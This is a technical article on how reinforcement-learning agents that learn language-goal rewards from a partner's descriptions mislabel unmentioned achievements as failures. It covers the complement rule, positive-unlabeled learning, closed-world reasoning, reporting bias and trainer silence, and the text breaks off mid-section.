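# Incomplete partner descriptions and false negatives in learned language-goal rewards

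## Agents that learn what success means from a partner's descriptions

A language-goal reward function is a program that takes a situation and a sentence, such as "grasp red cat", and outputs whether the sentence is true of the situation. Programmers can write such a function by hand when they know all the sentences beforehand. Around 2019, researchers began building agents that instead learn the function from a partner who watches and describes what the agent does. This works well as long as the partner mentions everything the agent achieved, but when the partner leaves something out, the agent usually records it as a failure, and the learned function may then withhold reward for things the agent did.

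The agents described here are programs trained by reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error. At each step, an agent receives measurements of its surroundings, called the state (where the objects are, how large they are, whether the gripper is closed), and takes an action. A reward function gives the result a numerical score. The agent picks each action from the state using a rule called the policy, now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over an episode, which is one run from a starting scene to its end.

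A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, so one network can learn both to lift an object and to push it aside, and practice on one goal can help with others. The reward must also depend on the goal, since lifting the object should earn nothing when the goal is to push it aside. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact code for the goal, which the policy reads, and R is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal.

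In most multi-goal work, engineers choose the goals and write the rewards. An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end) sets its own goals and learns to reach them without external reward. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) excludes instruction-following agents from the term because they do not set their own goals. The survey by Colas and colleagues includes simple agents that choose among goals whose reward functions an engineer has supplied. An agent that learns from a partner's descriptions must also learn the reward function.

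### Why a language goal needs a classifier

If the goal is a position, say a gripper at a certain point on a table, the reward function needs no learning:

R(s | z) = 1 if D(φ(s), z) < ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here φ(s) picks the gripper's coordinates out of the state s, z is the target point, D is a distance and ε is the tolerance. "Grow any blue thing" has no such target point. A blue cat that has grown satisfies it, and so does a blue rose that has grown on the other side of the scene, regardless of the other objects. A state either satisfies this goal or doesn't, so Colas and colleagues describe the goal's reward function as a binary classifier, which labels each pair of state and goal as "achieved" (1) or "not achieved" (0).

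Classifiers of this kind need labelled examples of both success and failure. If a classifier is trained only on successes, the simplest rule that fits its data is to label everything a success. A partner who describes what the agent did supplies only successes, so the agent has to get examples of failure from another source.

### The Playground environment

LE2 (Language Enhanced Exploration) and IMAGINE set the pattern for these agents. *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* (Lair, Colas and colleagues, 2019) introduced LE2, which controls a simulated robotic arm with two sticks and two objects to pick up. Its partner is a program with a fixed list of 51 descriptions, from "shift the hand lower" to "move the magnet to the top right area". *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues,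 2020) introduced IMAGINE and an environment made for it, Playground.

Playground is a flat square in which the agent, drawn as a hand, can move, grasp objects and release them. Each scene holds three objects out of 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies, food and water. Every object is some shade of red, blue or green and has a random size and position. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. The agent receives each object's features as numbers rather than images, but those numbers don't indicate that a cat is an animal, so the agent can learn that category only from the partner's descriptions.

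A small grammar generates the descriptions of the 256 achievable goals. *Go* takes a zone ("go bottom left"). *Grasp* takes a colour or "any", followed by an object or a category ("grasp red cat", "grasp any plant"), or the form "any red thing". *Grow* follows the same pattern for living things. Many of these descriptions can be true of the same outcome. An agent that finishes an episode holding a red cat has achieved "grasp red cat", "grasp any cat", "grasp any red thing", "grasp red living_thing" and "grasp any living_thing", and perhaps a *go* goal, depending on where it stopped.

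The partner, again a program, uses only 192 of the 256 sentences, the training goals. Colas and colleagues reserve the other 64, which include every goal about growing plants and every goal containing the word "flower", to test whether the agent can understand goals it has never heard. Leaving these sentences out does not cause false negatives, because the agent infers failures only for known goals, and a goal becomes known only after the partner has said it once. False negatives arise when the partner has used a sentence before but omits it on a later occasion when it is true.

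### One pass through the learning loop

Once an IMAGINE agent has collected some goals, it draws one at random, such as "grasp red cat", and passes it to the partner, who puts a red cat in the scene with two random objects. For a *grow* goal, the partner also adds a suitable supply. The policy then moves the hand until the episode ends, and the agent stores every step in memory. Before the agent has any goals, the policy receives a random vector instead.

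The partner sees only the final state, but it can still tell that an object has grown because the state includes the difference between each object's current and initial measurements. It returns sentences that are true of that state, such as "you grasp red cat". The agent removes the "you" and adds any new descriptions to its known goals. It therefore discovers goals by accident. In LE2, for example, a stray movement might leave the arm's hand lower than it began. Once the partner describes this, the agent can try to lower the hand on purpose. The agent discovers easy goals first this way, and harder ones while practising the easy ones.

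Each sentence the partner said is then paired with the final state and labeled a success for training the classifier, and each known goal the partner did not mention is labeled a failure for that state. The classifier trains on these pairs periodically, every 1,200 episodes in IMAGINE. LE2 uses a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and represents a sentence by averaging pretrained word vectors. IMAGINE uses a neural network and trains the sentence encoder along with it. The network evaluates each object separately and returns 1 if at least one passes, so it does not have to relearn what a cat is for each position in the object list.

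The policy then trains on the stored steps. The classifier computes the reward for each step from the state and the goal, without input from the partner, so the agent can practise when nobody is watching and can practise goals that nobody has described. IMAGINE creates such goals by recombining sentences. For example, it forms "grow green tree" from "grasp red lion", "grow red lion" and "grasp green tree".

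The agents' behaviour towards plants shows how much the policy depends on the classifier. Agents that had learned from descriptions to grow animals at first brought food and water to plants equally often. Once they began to set themselves plant goals, they shifted towards water, because the classifier counted those goals as achieved only when they brought water. No description had covered this. The policy also has no other source of reward to offset the classifier's errors.

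Learning the reward function slows an agent down even when its partner reports everything. Lair and colleagues compared LE2 with an agent that had access to the true reward function. That agent reached an average success rate of up to 98% over the 51 goals. LE2 kept up on roughly the easier half of the goals, then fell behind, but eventually mastered almost all of them. Lair and colleagues attribute the delay to the classifier's inaccuracy early in training.

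Colas and colleagues describe IMAGINE's default partner as precise (whatever it says is true), exhaustive (it states every valid description it has for the episode) and always present. They also tested less talkative partners, whereas Lair and colleagues left partial descriptions to future work.

Several later agents with language goals do not face this question because they do not learn rewards from a partner. *SAC-GLAM* (2024) uses a text version of Playground with six objects, where the environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches its goal. *MAGELLAN* (2025) focuses on choosing among very many language goals by estimating where the agent's competence is changing fastest. In *HERAKLES* (2025), Carta, Gaven and colleagues assume that another mechanism has already produced the goals and their reward functions, and study how an agent can build hard skills out of easier ones.

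### Hindsight relabelling

Early in training, an agent misses most of its goals and earns no reward for those attempts. Hindsight relabelling lets the agent learn from these episodes by replaying them as if it had been pursuing a goal it did reach. For example, if a gripper aims for point A but stops at point B, the recording can still be used as an example of reaching B.

Relabelling an episode with the goal it reached is easy when goals are positions, because the data records the point reached. When goals are sentences, something has to work out which sentence the episode made true. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that was told to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape in it instead. The method uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to infer from the video which instruction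 the robot did carry out, in this case "put the tape in the bowl". A separate query then scores the episodes against the new instruction as 1, 0 or, when the outcome is ambiguous, 0.5. On a physical robot arm, the method raised success on a task from 0% to 56% within 160 training attempts, compared with 22% for the same training algorithm without relabelling.

LE2 and IMAGINE use the learned classifier to relabel past experience with new goals. For each stored step, IMAGINE runs the classifier over 40 candidate goals and, half of the time, substitutes one that the classifier accepts, if there is one. The classifier therefore both scores the goal under practice and determines which past episodes count as examples of which goals. If it fails to recognise an achievement, the agent gets no reward for it during practice, and the episode is not relabelled with that goal.

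### False negatives and false positives

Suppose a girl tidies her room and feeds the cat. Her father fills in her chore chart but remembers only the room, so he puts a cross beside "feed the cat". The cross is a false negative because she reached the goal but is marked as not having reached it. If she had instead put the tin of cat food back unopened, and he had ticked "feed the cat" because he saw her carrying it, the tick would be a false positive.

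False positives and false negatives can occur both in the labels the classifier learns from and in its later predictions on new states. A wrong label need not lead to a wrong prediction, since the classifier may average out a few mistakes among many correct examples. The kind of label error also depends on the partner. A precise but forgetful partner never causes a false positive label, so any wrong labels mark successes as failures.

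Reward models that rely on large pretrained networks often err towards reporting success instead. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 to score a video of a robot folding a shirt on the task "unfolding the shirt". The model produced a formula that rewarded any change between one frame and the next. To fix this, they have one model call describe the video without being given the task, and a second call judge the description against the task. They found that this can cause false negatives, because the description may omit a detail that the judgment depends on. To limit this, they give the first call a mixed list of relevant and irrelevant things in the scene.

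LE2 and IMAGINE have no such safeguard, and they don't need one with their default partners. The agent treats the partner's list as complete, and the program that writes the list ensures that it is. People do not give complete lists. Somebody watching the hand close on the red cat would probably say only "you picked up the cat", and the agent would record every other known goal it had just achieved as a failure.

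## How an unmentioned goal becomes a failure label

Those wrong labels come from the rule by which the agent infers its failures. Lair and colleagues state it for LE2 in terms of two sets. Write G_d for the goals the agent has discovered so far and G_a for the goals the partner reports after an episode. The missed goals are then

G_m = G_d − G_a.

Colas and colleagues give the same rule for IMAGINE as

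G_na(s_T) = G_known \ D_SP(s_T),

where s_T is the final state of the episode, D_SP(s_T) is the set of sentences the social partner returns for that state, and the backslash means "except". Both formulas express the complement rule, and the goals they pick out get the label 0.

The rule is correct only if the partner is exhaustive. LE2's notation hides this a little, since Lair and colleagues define G_a as the goals the agent achieved and take the partner's report to be the same set. To see what happens when the two sets differ, let A(s_T) be the goals that are in fact true of the final state. If the partner never says anything untrue, the rule catches every real failure, but it also catches

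false negatives = (G_known ∩ A(s_T)) \ D_SP(s_T),

the goals that the agent knows, did achieve and did not hear about. This set is empty only when the partner mentions every known goal that the agent achieved. Exhaustiveness guarantees that.

When the partner mentions every goal the agent achieved, the rule lets a single description correctly label all of the agent's goals. Lair and colleagues call the rule very convenient. Their one complaint is that it produces imbalanced data, because an agent misses most of its goals on any given occasion. For some goals, as much as 95% of the examples are failures.

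### One red chair

Suppose an episode in Playground ends with the hand holding a red chair, and nothing has grown. Apart from the *go* goals, which depend on where the hand stopped, five sentences in the grammar are true of this ending. Colas and colleagues hold none of them back for testing. The agent has heard all five before, but this time the partner says only "you grasp red chair".

| Known goal | True of the final state? | Mentioned? | Label | |
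|---|---|---|---|---|
| grasp red chair | yes | yes | 1 | correct |
| grasp any chair | yes | no | 0 | false negative |
| grasp red furniture | yes | no | 0 | false negative |
| grasp any furniture | yes | no | 0 | false negative |
| grasp any red thing | yes | no | 0 | false negative |
| grasp blue cat | no | no | 0 | correct |

The agent labels both "grasp any chair" and "grasp blue cat" as 0, and the stored data does not show whether one label is more doubtful than the other.

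An agent that has discovered the partner's whole vocabulary knows about 180 *grasp* and *grow* sentences. After this episode it stores one success and roughly 180 failures, of which four are wrong. Those four are about 2% of the failure labels but 80% of the episode's successes. The lost successes matter more for the classifier because successes are the scarce part of its data.

### Why the errors multiply

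The number of false negatives in an episode depends on how many true sentences the agent already knows. If "grasp red chair" is the first thing the partner ever says, the list contains nothing else and the agent makes no mistake. If the agent has also heard "grasp any furniture", it makes one. If the partner mentions each true sentence with probability e, the mention rate, an episode produces on average

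(1 − e) × |G_known ∩ A(s_T)|

false negatives, where the bars count the goals in the set. This number rises as the agent learns more sentences, so an agent with a larger repertoire collects more wrong labels from the same partner. With IMAGINE's default partner the list fills early. Colas and colleagues report that their agents discovered all the training goals within the first epochs, of 600 episodes each, in runs whose half-way point was 48,000 episodes. A less talkative partner would fill it more slowly, but for most of a long run the list would still be close to its full size.

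Overlap between goals matters just as much. If the goals were separate target points for the gripper, an episode could satisfy only one, and a partner who named it would leave nothing out. In Playground, a colour or "any" combines with a type or a category, so holding a red chair makes four such sentences true, and "any red thing" makes five. A red rose belongs to two categories, *plant* and *living_thing*, so holding one makes seven sentences true, and a partner who says only one creates six false negatives. Each further optional detail, such as size, would roughly double the count. Colas and colleagues suggest extending the language to relations between objects ("grasp any X left of Y"), which would add more true sentences for every neighbouring object.

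LE2's goals overlap for a different reason. Hard achievements include easy ones, so its arm has to pick up the magnetic stick before it can pick up the magnet. Suppose it picks up both and carries them up and to the right, into the top right area. Eleven of Lair and colleagues' 51 descriptions are then true, because the hand, the stick and the magnet have each moved right, moved higher and reached the top right area, and the arm has grasped the stick and the magnet. A human onlooker would probably mention only the magnet, and the agent would then label some of the simplest things it can do as failures.

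### Never mentioned and sometimes mentioned

The complement rule treats a goal a partner never mentions very differently from one the partner mentions only some of the time.

A sentence that the partner never says, like the 64 held back in Playground, gets no labels, right or wrong. The agent can select that goal only if it makes up the sentence itself, as IMAGINE's agents did with their plant goals. Its classifier then has to judge the goal using words it learned from other sentences.

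A sentence that the partner says only sometimes gets contradictory labels. Two episodes can end almost identically, with the hand holding a red chair, but one labels "grasp any chair" 1 and the other labels it 0. With a mention rate of 0.2, the agent needs five achievements of a goal on average to hear the sentence for the first time. After that, it stores four out of five achievements in memory as failures.

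How the agent labels achievements that came before the partner first mentioned the goal depends on when it infers failures. Colas and colleagues' pseudocode stores only the successes. They write that the memory "infers" the failures, but it is unclear whether this happens when the episode ends or later, when the agent assembles a training batch. If the partner describes every achievement, the timing makes no difference, because a goal enters the list the first time the agent achieves it, so every earlier episode really was a failure. With a partner who forgets to mention some achievements, late inference would be worse, because the agent would apply its current, longer list of goals to old episodes and label as failures achievements that it had no name for at the time.

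False labels for one sentence may also affect sentences the partner never uses. IMAGINE trains its sentence encoder together with the classifier, so it learns the meanings of "chair" and "any" from every sentence that contains them. If most examples of "grasp any chair" carry the wrong label, the agent could also misinterpret sentences it makes up from the same words. Neither paper measures this.

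### What a classifier learns from contradictory labels

Take one goal, "grasp any chair", and let y(s) be 1 if the goal is true of state s and 0 if it is not. Let L be the label that the complement rule assigns, which is 1 exactly when the partner mentions the goal. A precise partner never mentions a goal the agent did not achieve, so L is always 0 where y(s) = 0. Where y(s) = 1, suppose that the partner mentions the goal with the same probability e whatever the state looks like. Then

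P(L = 1 | s) = e × y(s).

On real successes a share e of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0, and nothing in the state separates the two groups. Neural-network classifiers usually train on the logarithmic loss, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. If the network outputs p for these states, its average loss is

−e ln p − (1 − e) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − e)/(1 − p) = e/p, so p = e. The trained classifier therefore outputs the mention rate on a true success.

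IMAGINE counts a goal as achieved when the score for at least one object is above 0.5. Suppose the partner picks one of the five red-chair sentences at random each time, so that each has a mention rate of e = 0.2. After a hundred episodes that end with the hand on a red chair, "grasp any chair" has about twenty labels of 1 and eighty of 0. The classifier's output settles near 0.2, below the threshold, so the agent gets no reward for grasping the chair. The same happens with the other four sentences, although the partner keeps confirming all of them. More such episodes don't help, because they only bring the output closer to 0.2. At a mention rate of 0.6, the classifier would eventually recognise every success, even though 40% of the labels on successes were wrong.

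This calculation does not appear in the papers on LE2 and IMAGINE, and the 0.2 is arithmetic rather than a measurement on a trained agent, but the statistics behind it are well established. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) studied databases in which experts have marked some positive examples and left everything else unmarked, such as a specialised protein collection with missing entries. They proved that a classifier trained to separate marked from unmarked examples outputs the true probability that an example is positive, multiplied by a constant c. This constant is the probability that a positive example is marked, which here is the mention rate. The classifier's output therefore cannot exceed c. They tested this on 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, marking 20% of the positives and treating all the other points as negative. The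 classifier's average output on 20 held-out marked points was 0.1928, close to the 0.2 that the proof predicts.

Elkan and Noto also observe that multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't change the order of the examples. A classifier that outputs 0.2 for every held chair and 0 for everything else separates the two perfectly, and the agent misses the success only because it uses a threshold of 0.5. The statistical corrections discussed later, which treat unmentioned goals as unlabeled examples, use this fact.

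The result depends on several assumptions, and some of them fail in the agents themselves:

- **The training data keep their natural proportions.** LE2 and IMAGINE both force batches to contain about 20% positives for each goal, which moves the output away from e.
- **The output behaves like a probability.** Elkan and Noto warn that logistic regression usually meets this condition and decision trees usually do not. LE2's classifier is a forest of decision trees, so its scores may differ from e even when most of its labels on true successes are 0.
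- **There is plenty of data.** If e = 0.6 and the agent has achieved a goal only five times since it learned the sentence, there is a 32% chance that most of the five labels are 0. With fifty achievements, the chance falls to about 6%. New goals are therefore vulnerable even with a fairly talkative partner.
- **Mention does not depend on the state.** This is the least realistic of the four.

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) argues that most data of this type are biased, for instance because people mark the examples that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. If the mention rate varies with the state, the classifier's output on each success is the mention rate for that kind of state. Suppose a partner says "grasp any chair" nine times out of ten when the chair is large and one time in ten when it is small. The classifier would output 0.9 for large chairs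 and 0.1 for small ones, and the agent would practise "grasp any chair" as if it meant grasping a large one. An average mention rate of 0.5 would hide this difference. Even a partner who picks a true sentence at random departs slightly from the assumption, because "grasp any red thing" competes with four other true sentences when the object is a chair and with six when it is a rose. The outputs would then be 0.2 and 0.14, both too low to earn a reward.

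The agent would struggle to detect any of this from its own records. IMAGINE stops each round of classifier training when the F1 score stops improving on held-out examples from recent episodes. F1 combines the share of "achieved" predictions that are correct with the share of successes the classifier detects. The complement rule probably also produced the labels on the held-out examples. If so, at e = 0.2 a classifier that recognised every success would detect all the labelled ones, but four-fifths of its "achieved" predictions would count as false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.33. Lair and colleagues scored LE2's classifier against the true rewards. This check stays reliable whatever the partner omits, but only an experimenter who has those rewards can use it.

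### Closed and open worlds

Database researchers had faced the same problem decades earlier. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two ways of reading a missing entry. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that cannot be proved from the database is false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, we conclude that the flight does not connect those cities. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved from the database is unknown.

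Reiter adopted the closed-world assumption for a practical reason, similar to Lair and colleagues' reason for inferring failures. Negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so listing them all may be impossible. He also made clear that the assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. That is reasonable for an airline, which decides where its flights go and can be expected to have them all on file, and for IMAGINE's default partner, but not for a person watching the hand.

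The complement rule is cruder than Reiter's version. Reiter treats a statement as false only if it does not follow from the database, which can contain general rules as well as single facts. With rules stating that a red chair is a chair, a piece of furniture and a red thing, "grasp red chair" would imply the other four sentences, and none of them would count as false. The complement rule counts a sentence as false whenever it is missing from the partner's list. An agent in Playground couldn't start with such rules, since it has to learn from descriptions which objects are furniture.

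Reiter also showed that the closed-world assumption can produce contradictions. Suppose a database contains only the statement that a property holds of a or of b. Neither half follows from the statement, so both are assumed false, which contradicts it. The same problem arises when a partner says only "you grasp any chair" and the agent knows the sentences for red, blue and green chairs. The agent labels all three as failures. Its labels for that episode could all be true only if the chair were some other color, and Playground has no such chair.

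Knowledge graphs store facts as links between entities, such as a person linked to a town by "born in". A closed-world reading can fit them badly when people have gathered the data piecemeal. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reports that the place of birth was missing for 71% of the people in Freebase, a large collaborative knowledge graph. A closed-world reading would imply that these people were born nowhere. An open-world reading avoids that mistake but never gives "no" as an answer. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a database with 500 songs by Bob Dylan, which would still have to answer "maybe" when asked whether he wrote the anthem of Vanuatu. An agent that read its partner's descriptions this way would have no failures to train on.

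*Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) calls both readings somewhat extreme, and researchers have proposed several positions in between. One is the partial completeness assumption, described in the survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023). Under this assumption, if the graph gives at least one value for a property of an entity, it gives all of them, and if it gives none, the question stays open. For the red chair, this would help with the *go* goals, because the partner said nothing about where the hand stopped and the agent would leave those goals unlabelled. It would not help with the *grasp* goals, because the partner did say one *grasp* sentence and the agent would take it as the complete list. The assumption suits properties like place of birth, where one value excludes the others, but several of Playground's *grasp* sentences can be true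 of the same action.

*Start from Zero* (2024) accounts for overlap between relations when judging predicted links. Two entities can have two similar relations at once, such as "has father" and "has parents", so the method counts a missing link as false only if it is not similar to one already present. Under a comparable rule, an agent in Playground would not infer that "grasp any chair" failed when the partner has just said "grasp red chair", but would still infer that "grasp blue cat" failed. The agent would need a measure of which sentences tend to be true together, and with a selective partner it would have to learn that measure from the same incomplete descriptions.

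## What partners leave out and what their silence tells

The partners in LE2 and IMAGINE are programs, so the experimenter decides what they leave out. A human partner decides what to leave out after each episode, based on what happened. A single mention rate averages over these choices.

A person watching the hand says "you grasped a chair" only if she notices the grasp, thinks it worth mentioning and bothers to say it. If she notices 80% of achievements, thinks 80% of those worth mentioning and speaks up about 75% of those, she describes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 48% of all achievements. A classifier trained on her descriptions would score achievements at about 0.48, just under the 0.5 threshold, and so never reward the goal.

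The partner is more likely to miss a small object than a large one, and she may say less if she has to type or if several things happened at once. The mention rate is therefore better written as a function e(g, s), the probability that she mentions goal g when g is true of state s.

What a partner leaves out can also change over time. If a partner comments on new achievements and stops commenting on familiar ones, the agent hears each sentence early, adds it to its known goals, and then records most of its later successes at that goal as failures. As the agent gets better at grasping chairs, for example, it records more successful grasps as failures.

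### What people leave out of text and captions

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared how often people write about things with how common those things are, using phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. Phrases like "my head" and "her head" appeared 18.9 million times, while the same phrases with "spleen" appeared 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has both. "Murdered" appeared more than four times as often as "hugged", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". The United States had 83 plane accidents and about 101,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006, but plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

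They call this gap between the world and its description reporting bias, and offer some hypotheses about it. People rarely state what the listener would expect, so they mention a blue pencil but not a yellow one. They do mention expected things they value, such as the homes a forest fire destroyed, and skip unusual but trivial things, such as a scratch on someone's arm. What they skip also varies with the kind of writing.

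They also describe how people state one fact and leave out another that it usually implies, a pattern that applies to overlapping goals. We say that someone is a Canadian citizen without adding that she was born in Canada, but we do say "Egyptian-born Canadian" when the usual implication is false. A partner who says "you grasped the red chair" would leave out "you grasped a chair" for the same reason, which is how one description of a red chair produced four false negatives.

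These counts are indirect evidence about partners, because they reflect what writers chose to tell strangers rather than how often someone who saw an event reported it. They also depend on the exact phrase counted, since a count of "breathed" misses "was breathing".

Photo captions come closer, because researchers can check them against the photo. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) used MS COCO, a collection of photos with both human-written captions and separate object labels. For 73 kinds of object that appear in both, they measured how often an object was in the photo but not in the captions. Captions mentioned the most often omitted kind only about half as often as it appeared. For many kinds, most of the missed objects were small or medium-sized. Each photo has five captions, and a word counts as mentioned if any of them contains it, so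 a single describer would leave out more.

Their examples show that the same thing can be worth saying in one picture and not in another. A caption mentions the bicycle in one photo but not in another, where it is incidental to the scene. People call a Vespa yellow but don't call bananas yellow. To test whether omission really depends on the picture, Misra and colleagues modelled the describer. If I is the image, y is whether people mention a concept and z is whether it is present, their model is

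h(y | I) = Σ_z r(y | z, I) × v(z | I).

Here v estimates whether the concept is in the picture, and r estimates whether people would mention it, given that it is or isn't there. The model trains only on what people wrote, so it doesn't need labels for what was in the picture.

They scored predictions of 1,000 common caption words by mean average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones. A standard classifier scored 34.0. Adding an r that was the same for every image raised this to only 34.3, while letting r depend on the image raised it to 36.3. Almost all of this modest gain therefore came from letting the omissions vary with the picture. On whether the 73 kinds of object were actually present, the standard classifier scored 63.7, the v part of the new model 66.8, and a classifier trained on the true labels 76.3. Modelling the describer thus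 closed about a quarter of the gap between the standard classifier and the one trained on true labels.

Misra and colleagues also cite psychological research finding that people name a property when they need it to tell objects apart. In Playground, a partner with this habit would say "red cat" only when the scene held another cat of a different colour. If the program draws the two extra objects evenly from the 32 types, about 6% of scenes contain a second cat. The partner would say "you grasped the cat" nearly every time, so "grasp red cat" would almost never get a positive label, even though the agent had asked for a red cat.

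Models that describe what they are shown can leave things out as well, as Memmel and colleagues found with their video descriptions.

### What a listener may infer from silence

Gordon and Van Durme trace much of reporting bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Speakers therefore leave out what they think the listener doesn't need, and a listener who assumes they are following the maxim can draw conclusions from what they left out.

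The standard example is "I ate some of the cookies", which most people take to mean "some but not all". Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, explain it with the Rational Speech Acts framework, a mathematical model of how listeners reason about speakers. With three cookies on the plate, the calculation goes like this:

1. A listener who takes words literally hears "some" and gives one, two and three cookies a probability of 1/3 each. "All" would leave only three.
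2. A speaker prefers sentences that make the literal listener believe the truth. If she ate all three, "all" gives the truth a probability of 1 and "some" gives it 1/3. If she picks sentences in proportion to those numbers, she says "all" 75% of the time and "some" 25%. If she ate one or two, "some" is the only true option.
3. A listener who knows this hears "some" and weighs one, two and three cookies as 1, 1 and 0.25. The probability that she ate them all falls from 33% to 11%.

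The conclusion holds only if the speaker could have used a stronger sentence and would have preferred it. Otherwise, her silence is uninformative.

Suppose Playground also had a few goals about moving things, and a scene contains a red chair, a blue chair and a cat. The agent drags the red chair to the top left and stops there, and the partner says only "you moved a chair".

| Unsaid sentence | True? | What a careful listener concludes | Complement rule |
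|---|---|---|---|
| move both chairs | no | Probably false, since she would have said so | 0, correct |
| move any furniture | yes | True, since a chair is furniture | 0, wrong |
| move red chair | yes | Unclear, since the colour may not have mattered to her | 0, wrong |
| go top left | yes | Nothing, unless she cares where things end up | 0, wrong |

The maxim of quantity supports the label 0 for "move both chairs" and the opposite label for "move any furniture", which the partner left out because it was obvious. It would give the wrong label for "go top left", where she would not necessarily have reported the zone. A listener who assumes that she wasn't thinking about zones would correctly leave that label open, but would learn too little from a partner who always reports zones.

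Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the partner's habits. Let π be the probability that the agent reached the top left, before the partner says anything, and e the probability that she mentions it if it did. If she never claims it falsely, then after she has stayed silent the probability that the agent did reach it is

π(1 − e) / (π(1 − e) + 1 − π).

| | She reports 95% of arrivals | She reports 10% of arrivals |
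|---|---|---|
| The agent ends there 10% of the time | 0.6% | 9% |
| The agent ends there 70% of the time | 10% | 68% |

Under the complement rule, all four cells are 0%. That is nearly right for an agent that seldom reaches the zone and a partner who reports almost every arrival. For a skilled agent with a partner who doesn't care about zones, it is wrong two times out of three. The agent's sensors record where it stopped, but that doesn't help until it has learned what "top left" means, which it learns from these same labels.

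IMAGINE's partner has some information about relevance because it knows which goal the agent is about to practise. A person who knew that the agent was trying to reach the top left would probably comment if it got there, so her silence about that goal would be fair evidence of failure. Her silence about the other 180 or so goals would still mean little, but the complement rule treats silence the same way for every goal.

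People also report some failures. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", in which the speaker mentions what didn't happen because the listener would have expected it. A partner who said "you nearly had the chair" would give the agent a confirmed failure, which would be useful because it came from a near miss. The partners in LE2 and IMAGINE report only successes.

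### Trainers who give no feedback

The table above assumes that the agent knows e. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) showed in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that an agent can learn what a trainer's silence means. Dog trainers often reward good behaviour with treats and ignore the rest, so a dog that gets no treat probably did something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, a dog that gets no response probably did something right.

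In their model, the trainer judges whether an action was correct and gets it wrong with probability ε. If she thinks it was correct, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise gives a reward. If she thinks it was incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise gives a punishment. This gives

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

For a trainer who mostly rewards, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the probability of silence is 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a wrong one, so silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about six. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information about whether the action was correct. The complement rule in effect assumes a trainer with ε = 0, μ₊ = 0 and μ₋ = 1, who praises every success and never comments on a failure.

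Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog online. Rats approached from the edges of the screen, the dog ran to one side, and the volunteer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the trainer responded to most correct actions and ignored most incorrect ones. In 93, the trainer responded to most actions of both kinds. Only 6 sessions consisted mainly of punishment. When paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained the same dog, only 14% of their sessions were mostly reward. Loftin and colleagues had recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups, which probably explains much of the gap. Because the groups differed, an agent can't assume that silence means the same thing from one group of people as from another.

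Their algorithm SABL tracks the probability that each action is correct and updates it after every response, including silence. It needs to know the trainer's habits in advance. A second version, I-SABL, estimates these habits (μ₊ and μ₋) as it goes. Some actions get enough explicit feedback to show whether they are correct, and I-SABL can then measure how often the trainer stays silent after them. In a study with 26 volunteers who finished training at least one dog, I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL set to treat silence as uninformative.

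They also ran simulated trainers in a grid world where the agent had to work out which of 192 behaviours the trainer wanted. The numbers are the average steps it took:

| How the agent interprets silence | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the trainer's habit | 65 | 51 |
| Learns it along the way | 69 | 76 |
| Ignores silence | 153 | 191 |
| Assumes the opposite habit | failed in most runs | failed in most runs |

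Agents that ignored the trainer's silence took two to four times longer to learn the task than agents that knew the trainer's habit, but they still learned it. Agents that misread the silence usually failed to learn the task. When an agent doesn't know its partner's habits, leaving unmentioned goals unlabelled is therefore safer than risking a wrong interpretation of the silence.

Some of this may not carry over to partners who describe. Loftin and colleagues' trainers had only one action to judge at a time, whereas a describer picks from dozens of true sentences. The trainers could also punish, but a describer who reports only successes never confirms a failure, so the agent has less to calibrate against. Habits can also change during training. One volunteer began by rewarding every correct move and later rewarded only some of them at random, so silence went from a sign of error to something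 close to neutral. In the first volunteer study, though, about 85% of sessions kept to one strategy throughout.

### Speakers who choose words to be useful

The cookie example assumes a speaker who wants to be informative. Sumers and colleagues instead assume one who wants the listener to do well. Their setting is mushroom picking, where each mushroom has a colour and a texture, and each of these features adds to or subtracts from its value. The speaker can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or describe a feature ("blue is worth −2"). She chooses according to how much reward the listener can expect over the next H choices:

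U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future.

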